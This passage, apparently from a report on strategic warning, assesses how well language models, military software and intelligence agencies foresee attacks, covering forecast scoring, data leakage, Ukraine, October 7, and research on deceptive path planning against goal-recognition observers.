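A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. In the example with 1,000 pairs of states, a forecaster who gave every pair a 0.2 per cent chance of attack would score 0.002, about a fortieth of the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, without knowing anything about any particular pair. Brier scores can show which of two forecasters did better on the same questions, but a low score on its own is weak evidence of skill.

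Some of the methods that improve bots' forecasts also appeared in the experiments with analysts. Among the winners of Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, 86 per cent combined several forecasts for each question. Explicitly calculating base rates was also associated with better results. Adjusting a bot's probabilities to fit its past record improved its Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average, nearly as large as the October 2025 gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. As with the analysts' forecasts, this correction works only where there are many past answers to learn from.

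### When the answers leak into the test

Testing a language model on past events is much faster than waiting for new ones, but its training text may already contain the outcomes. A model asked in 2026 whether Russia would invade Ukraine in February 2022, for example, could answer correctly from memory. This problem, called data leakage, can make it seem that a model reasoned its way to an answer it had only recalled.

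Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study called *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, which found a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores when models only pretended not to know the outcome. Researchers can instead use only events after the end of the model's training data, but they may not know exactly when that data ends, and later rounds of training can add newer information.

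Leaks can also come through search. A program that looks for articles from before an event may find a page that was updated afterwards or that the search engine misdated. The choice of questions can also leak information about outcomes. Someone writing test questions in hindsight is more likely to ask about a border where fighting broke out than one where nothing happened, so a program that always predicts fighting will seem more accurate than it is.

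According to the review, several claims that models have matched the best human forecasters are doubtful because they rest on past questions. One system beat the human crowd on 177 old Metaculus questions, scoring 0.0934 against 0.0952, but only after a statistical adjustment that the researchers had not applied to the crowd's forecasts. The result did not hold up on a different set of questions. Another system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers estimated that leaks affected 1.65 per cent of its search results. They also ran a live test, but 64 questions were too few to show whether the system differed from the market consensus.

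### Five models and the Middle East war of 2026

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) avoids the problem of remembered outcomes by studying a war that began after the models' training had ended. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran, which fired back at American bases in the Gulf. The war soon killed Iran's supreme leader and disrupted the oil and gas trade.

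Li and colleagues picked 11 points between 27 February and 6 March, partly by asking five people in the Middle East which moments they remembered best. For each point, they collected news that 12 outlets had published between 1 February and that moment. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787, although the models received only the newest 480,000 characters. The team wrote 42 questions with checkable answers and asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 each question once. Two researchers read every response and extracted its probability. The team counted an event as having happened if it had occurred by the time they wrote the paper, at least a week after the question's date.

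The score for each answer was 1 minus the distance between the probability and the outcome. If a model gave a probability of 80 per cent to an event that happened, it scored 0.8. A model that answered 50 per cent to everything would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and the five models' scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.75.

| Theme | Questions | Average score | Question with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
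| Outbreak and first strikes | 13 | 0.74 | Could the United States put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of force? (0.48) |
| Spread to new countries and weapons | 13 | 0.67 | Is Iran likely to withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments? (0.18) |
| Economic shocks | 9 | 0.79 | Could international navies escort merchant ships? (0.34) |
| Political signalling | 7 | 0.67 | Are bodies such as the EU or the UN likely to push for negotiations? (0.33) |

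Li and colleagues conclude that models are better at tracing economic consequences than at interpreting ambiguous strategic intentions. This is plausible, because predicting that attacks on tankers will unsettle oil prices does not require knowing what any leader wants. But the evidence for this difference is weak, because the political signalling theme has only seven questions. Without the one about the EU and the UN, its average would be 0.73, about the same as the overall average.

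The score also rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who answers 70 per cent will score 0.58 on average, while one who answers 100 per cent will score 0.70. A model that was properly cautious about unclear political questions would therefore lose points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that bold answers can inflate the results, and they treat the numbers as secondary to their reading of the models' reasoning.

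### What the models expected before the first strikes

The questions dated 27 February, the day before the attack, come closest to a test of strategic warning. Asked whether the United States was likely to strike Iranian territory, the five models gave probabilities between 75 and 90 per cent. These were good forecasts but not necessarily difficult ones, because the models' input included a source's estimate, reported on 18 February, of a 90 per cent chance of American military action. A model could have done well by repeating that estimate.

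The models did worse when asked whether the United States might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. Qwen3.5 gave this a probability of 60 per cent, after giving strikes 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 gave 60 and 75 per cent, and Gemini 65 and 75. The two answers do not have to add up to 100 per cent, since a government can negotiate first and attack later, and the models were asked only what the United States "could" do. Still, the answers are hard to reconcile, much like those of the British analysts whose probabilities for four tribes added up to far more than 100 per cent.

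The models' open-ended answers about how the crisis would probably end were less accurate. All the models predicted a fairly quick settlement and described the American build-up mainly as pressure on Iran to make a deal. GPT-5.4 called it "coercive diplomacy rather than a final decision for immediate war". The attack came the next day, and an operation of that size could hardly have started unless the decision had already been made or was very close. So although GPT-5.4 correctly forecast the attack, it was probably wrong about American intentions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the probability of strikes at 90 per cent and that of the diplomatic path at 36 per cent, and wrote that President Trump could no longer withdraw such a large force without losing credibility.

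After the war began, the models were often sensible about threats. Iranian officials had spoken of a regional war without limits, but the models expected Iran to aim mainly at military bases. They were less reliable at judging how much politicians' words mattered. When British opposition figures such as Nigel Farage were calling on Britain to join the strikes, Gemini gave a 65 per cent chance that Britain would become directly involved, while Claude gave 18 per cent because the British navy had no warships in the area. Britain did not join directly during the period of the study. On whether the United States might send ground troops, the models reasoned that its stated aims, such as securing nuclear material, would be hard to achieve from the air, and they scored only 0.38. A government's public war aims may be a poor guide to what it is willing to do.

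Later news also seems to have leaked into the study. Li and colleagues publish the models' full answers to a question dated 28 February, which asked whether Iran would retaliate for the first strikes. Claude put the probability at 95 per cent. As evidence it cited Iranian missile attacks on American bases, which had already happened, and the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader, which the study dates to 3 March. The researchers had filtered articles by publication time, but a page that a news site keeps updating under its original date would get past that filter. Their quotations from 27 February contain no later news, but the error weakens confidence in the filter at every date.

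The more basic limit is that the study covers only one crisis, which ended in war. It includes no month in which American ships gathered and then went home, so nobody can tell whether the models recognised the signs of an attack or would predict one after any large enough build-up. The same objection applies to any single reported success, including commercial claims to have predicted the invasion of Ukraine. Estimating a false-alarm rate would require many build-ups, most of which ended peacefully.

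### Revising a forecast

Warning also depends on how quickly a forecaster changes a probability as evidence arrives. The war study did not measure this directly, because the researchers asked each question from scratch, with a longer file of news each time, and the models had no earlier answer to revise. Their overall forecast still shifted from a quick settlement to a long war of exhaustion. By 6 March the models typically expected a fragile pause in four to eight weeks and no lasting settlement for months or years.

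EvolveCast, a test by Zhangdie Yuan, Zifeng Ding and Andreas Vlachos (2025), measures how far language models revise their forecasts when given new information. According to Li and colleagues, the models usually revised them too little, and did so inconsistently.

These small errors add up. In the earlier example, three independent indicators should have raised the probability of an attack from 5 to 59 per cent. A model that treated each likelihood ratio as 1.7 instead of 3 would reach only 21 per cent, and an alarm set at 50 per cent would not go off. Yet if all three indicators followed from a single order, the correct probability would be 14 per cent, and 21 per cent would be closer to it than the 59 per cent reached by multiplying all three ratios. A model that underreacts to every report will be right about such overlapping evidence only by luck. To do better, it would have to identify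 which reports share a source.

### Forecasting an event and inferring an intention

None of these scores directly measures whether a model can tell what a leader has decided. Suppose armies gather on a border in 100 crises, and 30 of them end in an attack. A forecaster who says 30 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. He knows how often such crises end in war but cannot tell a leader who is bluffing from one who has ordered an attack. A forecaster with a good source in every cabinet might say 90 per cent in the 30 crises that end in an attack and 10 per cent in the others, which would score 0.01.

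A model that scored 0.12 would clearly be separating some crises from others, but not necessarily by intention. If strong states attack more often than weak ones, for example, a model could improve its score by using the balance of forces, a measure of capability, without any evidence about what a leader wants.

A better test would pair crises in which the forces, the terrain and the history of the dispute were similar, but a leader had decided to attack in only one of them. If the model gave that crisis a higher probability of war in most pairs, it would have detected some sign of the decision. The test would require records of what leaders had decided, including those who changed their minds, and historians usually get such records decades later. By then, the training text of language models would include the outcomes, but researchers could still test a language model trained only on text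 written before the crises, or a statistical model that was not given the names and dates.

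## Warning systems used in the field

Governments and firms already use machine learning to warn of real attacks. Most public information about these systems comes from people who built them, bought them or advise the companies that sell them, and none of the systems has a full public log of its right and wrong warnings. The best-documented one, Raven Sentry, had one of the easier tasks because the enemy it monitored attacked often.

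### Raven Sentry in Afghanistan

By 2019 the United States was withdrawing troops from Afghanistan while Taliban attacks were increasing. That October, a small team of American intelligence officers began building Raven Sentry, a program to estimate the risk of attacks on district and provincial centres and the number of casualties to expect. Colonel Thomas Spahr, who led the project, described it in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, and The Decoder's *AI warning system Raven Sentry* summarises his account.

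The team found that some insurgent attacks took place in the same spots, at the same time of year and with the same weapons as attacks on Soviet forces in the 1980s. With help from Silicon Valley engineers, the officers trained a neural network on three declassified databases of past attacks. The program monitored 17 commercial sources of geographical data, along with news, social media and weather reports. It rated an attack as more likely when the temperature was above 4°C, the moon was less than 30 per cent bright and no rain was falling. Political or military gatherings, movement along old infiltration routes and activity around known meeting places also raised its estimate of the risk. The program usually gave a warning only when several of these signs coincided.

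Spahr says that by October 2020 the system was 70 per cent accurate, about as good as human analysts but much faster. The meaning of that figure depends on how accuracy was measured. Suppose the program watches 100 towns for a week and the Taliban attack five of them. If accuracy is the share of towns it judged correctly, 70 per cent is very poor, because a program that never gave a warning would be right about 95. If accuracy is the share of warnings that were followed by attacks (the precision), 70 per cent is excellent, because it is 14 times the base rate. The second reading is more plausible, since the analysts kept using the system, but the figure would still not show how many attacks the system missed. The comparison with human analysts is also vague. It would matter, for example, whether they judged the same towns on the same days, and whether they had already seen the program's warnings.

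The analysts used the warnings to decide where to point spy satellites and listening equipment, which could then confirm or dismiss the danger. A false alarm therefore used up some satellite time, whereas a false alarm in Israel in 1973 meant calling up much of the workforce. Spahr also made his team work regular shifts in the operations centre, and he says officers trusted the system because they trusted the people who ran it.

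### A campaign and a single decision

The Americans already knew that the Taliban intended to fight, and they used Raven Sentry to predict where and when the next attack would come. The timing and place of attacks depended partly on conditions anyone could observe. A mild, dry, dark night makes an attack easier whatever a particular commander has decided, so the program was largely predicting opportunities. In 1973, by contrast, Israeli analysts could see an Egyptian army on the canal but needed to know whether Sadat had chosen to use it.

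Frequent attacks also make a system easier to train and check. If attacks follow 70 out of 100 warnings, the long-run precision is probably between about 61 and 79 per cent, and the team can learn this within a year or so. None of Egypt's 22 call-ups before October 1973 ended in an attack, so nobody could have measured the precision of a warning based on them.

Spahr expects opponents to learn to trick such systems, as Iraqi insurgents learned to burn tyres to confuse the sensors on American aircraft. He does not indicate whether the Taliban ever adapted to Raven Sentry, which shut down in 2021. Adapting would have had a drawback, since a commander who attacked under a full moon to avoid detection by the program would have given up the darkness that protected his men. A government planning one large attack can often deceive such systems more easily, by holding another military exercise.

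### Rhombus Power and the invasion of Ukraine

The best-known claim that a machine predicted a war concerns Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor. In *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, an Associated Press report, Bajak (2024) writes that the firm predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine "with 80% certainty four months in advance" for an unnamed American government client. Its chief executive, Anshu Roy, says its system uses more than 5,000 streams of data from open sources in 250 languages.

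Roy explained the method in The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion* (2023). In late 2021 the firm's platform, Guardian, detected unusual activity at certain strategic sites. It then searched its data on those places in more detail, including business transactions near Russian forces, the presence of important individuals and what they were buying. Roy said the results showed people doing what one does "when you're preparing for the long haul". In the same article Stanley McChrystal, a retired American general who advises the company, praised the use of AI for this kind of work.

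Roy's description is plausible, but it covers only the detection of preparations. A long exercise or bluff also needs supplies, so a person or a system still had to judge how likely each explanation was. Neither article explains where the 80 per cent figure came from, exactly what event it referred to, or by what date that event was supposed to happen.

Guardian's forecasts from the spring of 2021 would be a useful check on its reliability. That April, Russia gathered up to 80,000 troops near Ukraine, according to Ukrainian sources, which was more than it had used to annex Crimea in 2014, but it did not invade then. If Guardian also gave a high probability of invasion that spring, its later success is much weaker evidence of its reliability. Rhombus has not published its forecasts for that period, or any false alarms among its warnings about North Korean missile launches and Chinese space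 operations.

Success stories can also arise without skill. Suppose twenty firms independently make forecasts about Ukraine, and each has a one in five chance of predicting an invasion for reasons unrelated to Russia's plans. When Russia invades, four of them will be right on average, and there is about a 99 per cent chance that at least one will be. Firms have a strong incentive to tell reporters about correct forecasts and keep quiet about wrong ones.

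Once a claim is in print, it looks better supported than it is. Balakrishnan and colleagues call Rhombus's prediction "reportedly accurate" and cite the Associated Press report for it. Their other example is Raven Sentry. A Gradient Consulting post titled *The Economist* credits Rhombus with building that system too, though the firm promotes Rhombus. If the post is right, the two best-known successes of machine warning come from the same contractor.

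The firm's 2019 work on the trade in the opioid fentanyl is easier to judge, because investigators can check a list of names but could not check in October 2021 whether President Vladimir Putin intended to invade. Bajak reports that the firm identified twice as many companies in illegal or suspicious trade as analysts working without it, and 400 per cent more people.

Mueller and Rauh's Conflict Forecast, which predicts conflict from newspaper articles, shows how easily people can assign a meaning to a signal after the event. In April 2023 its program detected a surge of discussion of military activity in the Russian media. After the Wagner mercenary group mutinied two months later, one of the researchers said that the surge might have been a sign of the mutiny. But Russia was fighting a large war at the time, so the surge could also have preceded an offensive, a call-up or no major event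 at all.

### Who read Russia correctly

American and British intelligence had reached a similar conclusion by about the time of Rhombus's forecast. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024) report in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* that by October 2021 American intelligence considered a "significant strategic attack" likely. Other governments could see much the same Russian military build-up but judged it differently.

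| Government | Judgement before the invasion | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | An attack was likely, with Kyiv as a target, though Putin might decide late | Access to Russian leaders' plans, intercepts, satellite images, units that stayed in Belarus after an exercise |
| Estonia | Russia would be ready for a full-scale attack from the second half of February and lacked only a political decision | Upwards of 150,000 troops, the largest Russian build-up in 30 years |
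| France | An invasion was possible, but Russia had better options and would at least wait for good weather | A clear picture of the build-up and a belief that conquest would cost too much |
| Germany | Russia was prepared to attack but had not decided | Many possible courses of action, with diplomacy still under way |
| Ukraine | Russia was probably bluffing, and any attack would come in the eastern Donbas region | Eight years of fighting there and difficult ground north of Kyiv |

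Secret sources probably account for most of the difference. American officials said they had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership and obtained its plans in "extraordinary detail". French analysts, who had followed the build-up closely, changed their minds the evening before the attack, when allies gave them more intelligence. They already accepted that the troops were there, so more satellite images would hardly have helped.

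Gustafson and colleagues accuse the French of mirror-imaging, because they assumed that costs that would deter a Western government would also deter Putin. The French were right about the costs. By August 2023, Russia had suffered about 300,000 casualties, according to American officials. But Putin appears to have expected a quick victory over a country that would not fight, and his soldiers packed dress uniforms for a parade.

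A program that inferred goals from costs, like those described earlier, would have made the French mistake if its builders had given it accurate costs. To predict the invasion, it would have needed Putin's own estimate of the costs, which was badly wrong. American analysts also thought Kyiv could fall within days. Underestimating Ukraine's strength may have helped them predict the invasion, because it made invading look as sensible to them as it did to Putin.

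The Estonian case also suggests that assumptions mattered. Estonia's foreign intelligence service is much smaller than France's, yet it took the threat more seriously, perhaps because Estonians had fewer illusions about Russia. It may also have received American intelligence earlier, so either factor could explain the difference. Ukraine's leaders had American and British assessments but doubted them. They also had a reason to play down the danger, since President Volodymyr Zelensky feared panic and damage to the economy.

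Even the agencies with the best sources were unsure about timing. American officials thought Russia was likely to invade on 20 January 2022, and President Joe Biden told allies that the invasion could come on 16 February. It came on 24 February. Judged by date alone, the January forecast was a false alarm, although it was right about Russia's intentions. In December 2021 the White House had said that Putin had not yet made a decision. If that was true, Guardian had no decision to detect in October, and 80 per cent was an estimate of what he would later choose.

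A source in British defence intelligence told *The Economist* that algorithms like Raven Sentry's would have made things "much easier" before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They might well have saved analysts time tracking Russian units. But France and Ukraine went wrong later, when they had to explain why the units were there.

### The attack plan Israel already had

Israeli intelligence had a copy of Hamas's invasion plan before the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas-led fighters killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. The Israelis called the plan "Jericho Wall". According to an Israeli military report described by the German broadcaster DW, Hamas began to discuss a large attack after the Gaza war of 2014, and Yahya Sinwar developed the plan after he became its leader in Gaza in 2017. The plan was for Hamas fighters to surprise the Israeli division around the Gaza Strip and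 take hostages. Hamas considered carrying it out as early as May 2021.

Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan* reports that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic interception service, uncovered Hamas' plan more than a year before the attack and turned it into an intelligence report in 2022. Nobody briefed the head of the military's Operations Division on it. On the day of the attack, he first heard of unusual activity in Gaza at 2:30 a.m.

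In 1973 Israeli intelligence had not considered the limited war that Sadat was planning. Before the Hamas attack in 2023, it had the right hypothesis in writing but gave it too little weight. According to Israel Hayom's *Failure in handling intelligence* (2025), an inquiry by Shin Bet, the domestic security service, found that Israeli agencies mishandled Hamas's plan over several years and never made it a "reference scenario", one that forces must prepare to meet. According to a summary of the military's own inquiry, reported in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), senior officers had misunderstood Hamas for decades and underestimated both its capabilities and its intentions.

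With that belief in place, analysts could explain away the signs. Gat recounts that Hamas openly rehearsed a large border raid, even on television, and that military intelligence thought the exercises were meant to keep Hamas's fighters ready and eager. A more specific sign came the night before the attack, when Hamas members activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Shin Bet agents dismissed this because a similar number of cards had been activated at the same time a year earlier.

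One harmless precedent was a poor reason to dismiss the activation. If one such activation in ten preceded an attack, the first would still be harmless nine times out of ten. A program that only copied past frequencies would have made the same mistake, as it would have with Egypt's call-ups in 1973. At 4:30 a.m. the head of Shin Bet discussed the signs with his deputies, and a small team went south. Yet according to Gat, the forces on the border were not even on the standard alert at dawn. The soldiers would have lost some sleep, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack would have justified that alert. A probability that small helps only if commanders have agreed beforehand to act on it.

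### Whether automation contributed

The Israeli military's inquiries found that Israel relied too heavily on technological surveillance, according to a summary by the Center for Israel Education. Shin Bet had difficulty recruiting human sources in Gaza, and a failed operation in 2018 had badly damaged its network there. It installed sensors in Gaza, but Ynetnews reports that the agency admitted these did not fully close the gaps.

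Relying too much on sensors and interception to collect information is a different fault from letting a program interpret it. The closest public evidence on interpretation comes from Major General Roni Numa, whom the chief of staff appointed to investigate how the military handled Jericho Wall. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) quotes him as shocked that "very serious people" in the units believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture. A listener who knows a commander might notice his tone, or that he has stopped making his usual jokes, and a transcript can lose both.

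Numa's remark shows what some officers believed, but it does not establish that a machine transcribed a particular conversation, that a human listener would have understood it better, or that any automated system reported to commanders that an attack was unlikely. The public evidence therefore does not support blaming machine learning for the failure. It also does not support the claim that better software would have prevented it, because analysts already had the plan and the reports of the rehearsals.

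Other accounts attribute the 2023 failure to people. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study by Hanauer and Connell from the American research institute IDA, lists its main causes in its title. It opens with a warning that Hamas's training had shown Jericho Wall to be an "operative, practiced plan". Uri Bar-Joseph, the historian of the 1973 failure, told Milshtein (2026) in *50 years and one day* that many people in military intelligence gave warnings in 1973 but their chief ignored them, whereas most of the directorate was wrong in 2023.

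The record is still incomplete. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* notes that Numa's committee may examine military officials but not political leaders. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has refused to allow a state commission of inquiry, which he says would be biased. Three years after the attack there was still no commission, and *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reports that critics fear evidence is being lost. A full inquiry could still find that a program's output reassured someone.

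### Virtual leaders

The CIA has built a chatbot that bears more directly on intention. *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, says that analysts can use it to question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. CIA analysts have long written profiles of leaders from secret and public information to predict their behaviour, and the chatbot now helps with that work. Nand Mulchandani, the agency's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply his staff had put it into use, but he gave no figures for how often its answers matched what the real leaders did.

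Balakrishnan and colleagues think that such digital twins "could get us very close" to a leader's thinking, but the invasion of Ukraine shows how they could fail. Shortly before the attack, Putin said that Ukraine had never had "authentic statehood". A virtual Putin trained on his public statements would have had this as evidence that he might go to war, but it would also have had months of Russian denials that an invasion was coming. To choose between the two, the model would have needed a way to tell which statements were sincere. A virtual Russian minister might not have predicted the invasion either, since it surprised some members of the Russian government.

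The CIA could test the chatbot without waiting for a war by having it predict leaders' small decisions, such as how to answer a diplomatic note or whether to attend a summit. Analysts could record its prediction and their own before each decision, and after a year compare both with what the leaders did. Good results would be encouraging, but a leader who behaves predictably at summits may not do so when deciding whether to attack. If the agency has run such a trial, it has kept the results secret.

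Mulchandani has said that generative AI is best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but also of making things up. Osiris, the AI tool that American agencies acknowledge using most widely, is more modest. The CIA developed it to summarise open-source material and answer questions about it, and thousands of the agencies' analysts use it.

JANUS is a newer, more ambitious project that is still only a plan. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, it will combine open-source information, data from computer networks and signs of behaviour to interpret an adversary's early intentions. It extends the work of Osavul, a firm founded in 2022 after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Osavul's existing systems process 500 million signals a month for Ukrainian and EU institutions, but that figure does not measure how well they interpret those signals.

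The war with Iran that began in February 2026 has added little public evidence about warning systems in official use. Researchers outside government ran the study of five language models discussed earlier, using published news. Brenner blames one misjudgement in the war on President Trump, who was certain that the Iranian government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz. Software could have given him a different estimate, but nobody has published what American systems predicted.

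### Warnings that change the outcome

Even a complete log of warnings would be hard to interpret, because people act on warnings. Suppose Raven Sentry gave 100 warnings and the Taliban had planned an attack in 85 of those cases. If the American response leads the Taliban to call off 15 of the attacks, the log will show 70 correct warnings and 30 false alarms. If the team retrains the program on that log, the program may stop giving warnings in the places where they did the most good.

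Warnings can also make a program's precision look better than it is. Analysts who point satellites at a town after a warning may notice a small attack they would have missed elsewhere. The program's warning then counts as correct, while similar attacks in unwatched towns go unrecorded.

Researchers could measure the first effect by passing on a random half of the warnings and withholding the rest. If attacks followed 85 of every 100 withheld warnings and 70 of every 100 that commanders received, the warnings would have prevented about 15 attacks per 100 delivered. Commanders would not agree to this when soldiers' lives were at stake, though they might for minor threats. Where they refuse, researchers can record what commanders did after each warning and, where possible, ask captured fighters what they had planned.

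A warning of war between states usually concerns a single case, and it may affect the two sides differently. In early 2022 the United States and Britain published intelligence about Russia's plans, partly to expose its false claims in advance. The warnings did not stop Putin, but they gave Western governments time to send Ukraine anti-tank weapons and agree on sanctions. Zelensky thought the warnings could also help Russia. He asked Biden to "calm down the messaging", and later said that panic before the invasion would have driven people out of the country and made it easier to conquer. The scare cost Ukraine's economy an estimated 15 billion dollars or more.

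If Putin had sent his troops home in February 2022, Biden could have said that the warnings deterred him, and Zelensky could have said that Russia had been bluffing and that the warnings had needlessly cost Ukraine 15 billion dollars.

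## Laboratory tests against opponents who deceive

In a war game, the organisers can ask the enemy players what they intended and when they were bluffing. They can then count how many bluffs a program caught, which nobody could do for the Russian army in early 2022.

### Nine feints in a simulated city

DARPA ran such a test in 2005 for a programme called RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), which built software to predict an enemy's moves in street fighting. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments in which people fought over a computer model of a city. The friendly side, Blue, had 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles, and the enemy side, Red, had 20 small teams armed like insurgents. In a typical two-hour game, Blue had to protect certain buildings or rescue an aircrew. Each Blue commander played the same scenario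 twice, several days apart, once with RAID's predictions and once with predictions from four experienced staff. Red's players did not know which predictions Blue was using, and said afterwards that they could not tell.

Red's players attempted nine feints, which are moves meant to draw attention away from the real attack. The software flagged four of them and the human staff three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nine feints are also too few to measure the software's recall, because four of nine is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere between about 14 and 79 per cent. Ownby and Kott do not report how many genuine moves the software or the staff mistook for feints, so the precision of the alerts is unknown.

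RAID was much better at predicting movement. Its errors in forecasting where Red's teams would be over the next half hour were, on average, half as large as the staff's. In some games the software placed 19 of the 20 teams to within one building. The organisers had also told some Red teams to act out emotions such as fear. The software and the staff identified largely the same teams, but the software did so 10 to 15 minutes sooner. One commander left his flank unguarded because the software had labelled the team there cowardly, and that team never attacked.

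These advantages had little effect on the outcome of the games. Blue scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 24 per cent of the time. In the second experiment Blue averaged 75.5 points with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. Ownby and Kott reported 81 per cent statistical confidence in that difference, short of the usual 95.

The main caveat is that each side saw the position, strength and movement of every enemy team, as in chess, so Red could deceive only by feinting. For the next phase, the organisers planned to start each side with only about a quarter of that information. Players said RAID's strength was keeping track of all the teams at once. That would help in a street battle, but Israeli analysts in 1973 misjudged Egypt's intentions even though they had kept track of its divisions.

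### Planning a deception step by step

Other researchers have written programs that deceive. A program that recognises goals compares an agent's movements with efficient routes to each goal, and a deceiver who knows this can use the same calculation to choose his route. In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), Masters and Sardina worked out how long such a deceiver can delay discovery. They call a step truthful if the observer, having seen it, considers the true goal more probable than any other, and deceptive otherwise. The last deceptive point is the place after which every later step is truthful.

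Suppose a lorry leaves a depot for a bridge, and an observer thinks it may be going to either the bridge or an airfield. Each is 10 kilometres from the depot, they are 12 kilometres apart, and the lorry can drive straight across country. For each destination, the observer compares the distance the lorry still has to go with the distance from the depot. Since both are equally far from the depot, the observer considers the nearer one more probable. The driver can therefore keep the observer from favouring the bridge by staying at least as close to the airfield as to the bridge.

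The point closest to the bridge where this holds is halfway between the two destinations, 6 kilometres from each. If a is the distance from the start to the true goal, b the distance from the start to the false one, and c the distance between the two goals, the general formula is

(c + a − b) / 2

which here gives (12 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 6. No route, however cunning, can keep this observer guessing once the lorry is less than 6 kilometres from the bridge, so from there the driver should go straight to it.

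The direct route to the bridge is 10 kilometres, but it reveals the driver's destination from the start. He can stay ambiguous by driving to the halfway point and then turning towards the bridge. This adds 4 kilometres, and the observer has no reason to prefer either destination until he turns. Laying a false lead, by driving to the airfield first and then to the bridge, adds 12 kilometres to the direct route.

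The formula also shows why a good cover story is hard to see through. If the airfield were 1 kilometre from the bridge and still 10 from the depot, the driver could keep up the pretence until he was 500 metres from the bridge. Egypt did something similar in 1973 when it held exercises beside the Suez Canal, which it meant to cross.

Masters and Sardina tested several route-planning methods on 50 problems set on video game maps, each with four possible destinations. They checked the routes at intervals before the point where deception becomes impossible. The table gives the average cost of a route and the share of routes that still concealed the true goal halfway to that point and just before it.

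| How the agent planned its route | Average cost | Deceptive halfway | Deceptive near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the true goal | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| To a false goal first, then the true one | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Shortest route through the best last deceptive point | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| Cheapest route on which every step is deceptive | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

Complete deception made the trip only about 15 per cent longer. Even when agents did not try to deceive, their destinations were often hard to infer halfway through the trip, because efficient routes to different places may start in the same direction.

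Masters and Sardina assumed an observer who does not expect to be deceived, and thought this reasonable for a first encounter. The assumption persists in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), whose planner handles groups of agents and lets them change their false goals on the way, but models the adversary as a passive observer who expects them to take the best path.

### How far recognition falls

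The same approach works for plans that are not routes. Price, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, tested it on three kinds of problem, including a logistics task in which lorries and aircraft deliver packages. Two recognition programs ranked three possible goals as each plan unfolded. When the agent followed an efficient plan, the programs failed to rank the true goal first between 40 and 44 per cent of the time. When the agent pursued a false goal first, they failed 90 to 91 per cent of the time.

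That deception raised the average cost of a plan by about 55 per cent, from 13.7 to 21.3. Price and colleagues also tried a lower-cost method, in which the agent first moved to a state that was on average close to all the goals. These plans had an average cost of 16.7, but the programs failed only 41 to 48 per cent of the time, hardly more than with the efficient plans. Across all three kinds of problem, higher-cost plans tended to be more deceptive. This pattern matters more than the exact percentages, because there were only ten problems of each kind.

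Warning observers about deception may not help them much. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, showed partial routes to 69 people recruited online and told them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the route, the participants' guesses were close to random. They also misjudged the honest agents, and early on gave a wrong destination more probability than the true one. The deceptive agents still misled them after three-quarters of the route, when a simple recognition program that made no allowance for deception usually favoured the true destination.

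The warning may have led people to look for tricks in honest behaviour, but they were also generally less accurate than the program at judging efficient routes. They earned four dollars each, so they had little reason to think hard. Deceiving successfully also meant travelling farther, and some of the most evasive routes were more than four times as long as the direct one.

### Opponents who meet again

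In the logistics problems, a random guess among the three goals would have been wrong about 67 per cent of the time, so the deceptive plans made the programs do worse than chance. If a program's first choice is wrong nine times in ten, an observer who knows this can rule it out and guess between the other two goals, and he will be right about 45 per cent of the time.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested an observer that could learn from experience. It was a neural network trained on honest routes across a grid with five possible destinations. On each trip it received roughly the first half of the route and predicted the destination. The researchers then gave it the full route and the true destination, and it adjusted itself. They also gave the deceiver the observer's prediction. Each observer and deceiver interacted 400 times,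 and the researchers repeated the experiment 100 times.

An agent that used a fixed ambiguous strategy did well at first, because the observer had no experience of deception, but the observer gradually learned the strategy. A second agent changed its behaviour after every trip but still became less effective, because by the time it had adapted to the observer, the observer had changed again. A third agent also trained to anticipate how the observer would learn. Throughout the test, the observer assigned the lowest probability to this agent's true destination, though the agent's routes were slightly longer.

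In a further test, simulated pirates chased the agents towards whichever destination the observer thought most likely. As the number of previous encounters rose from 50 to 400, the observer's predictions helped the pirates catch every kind of agent more often, though the increase was slowest for the agent that anticipated the observer's learning.

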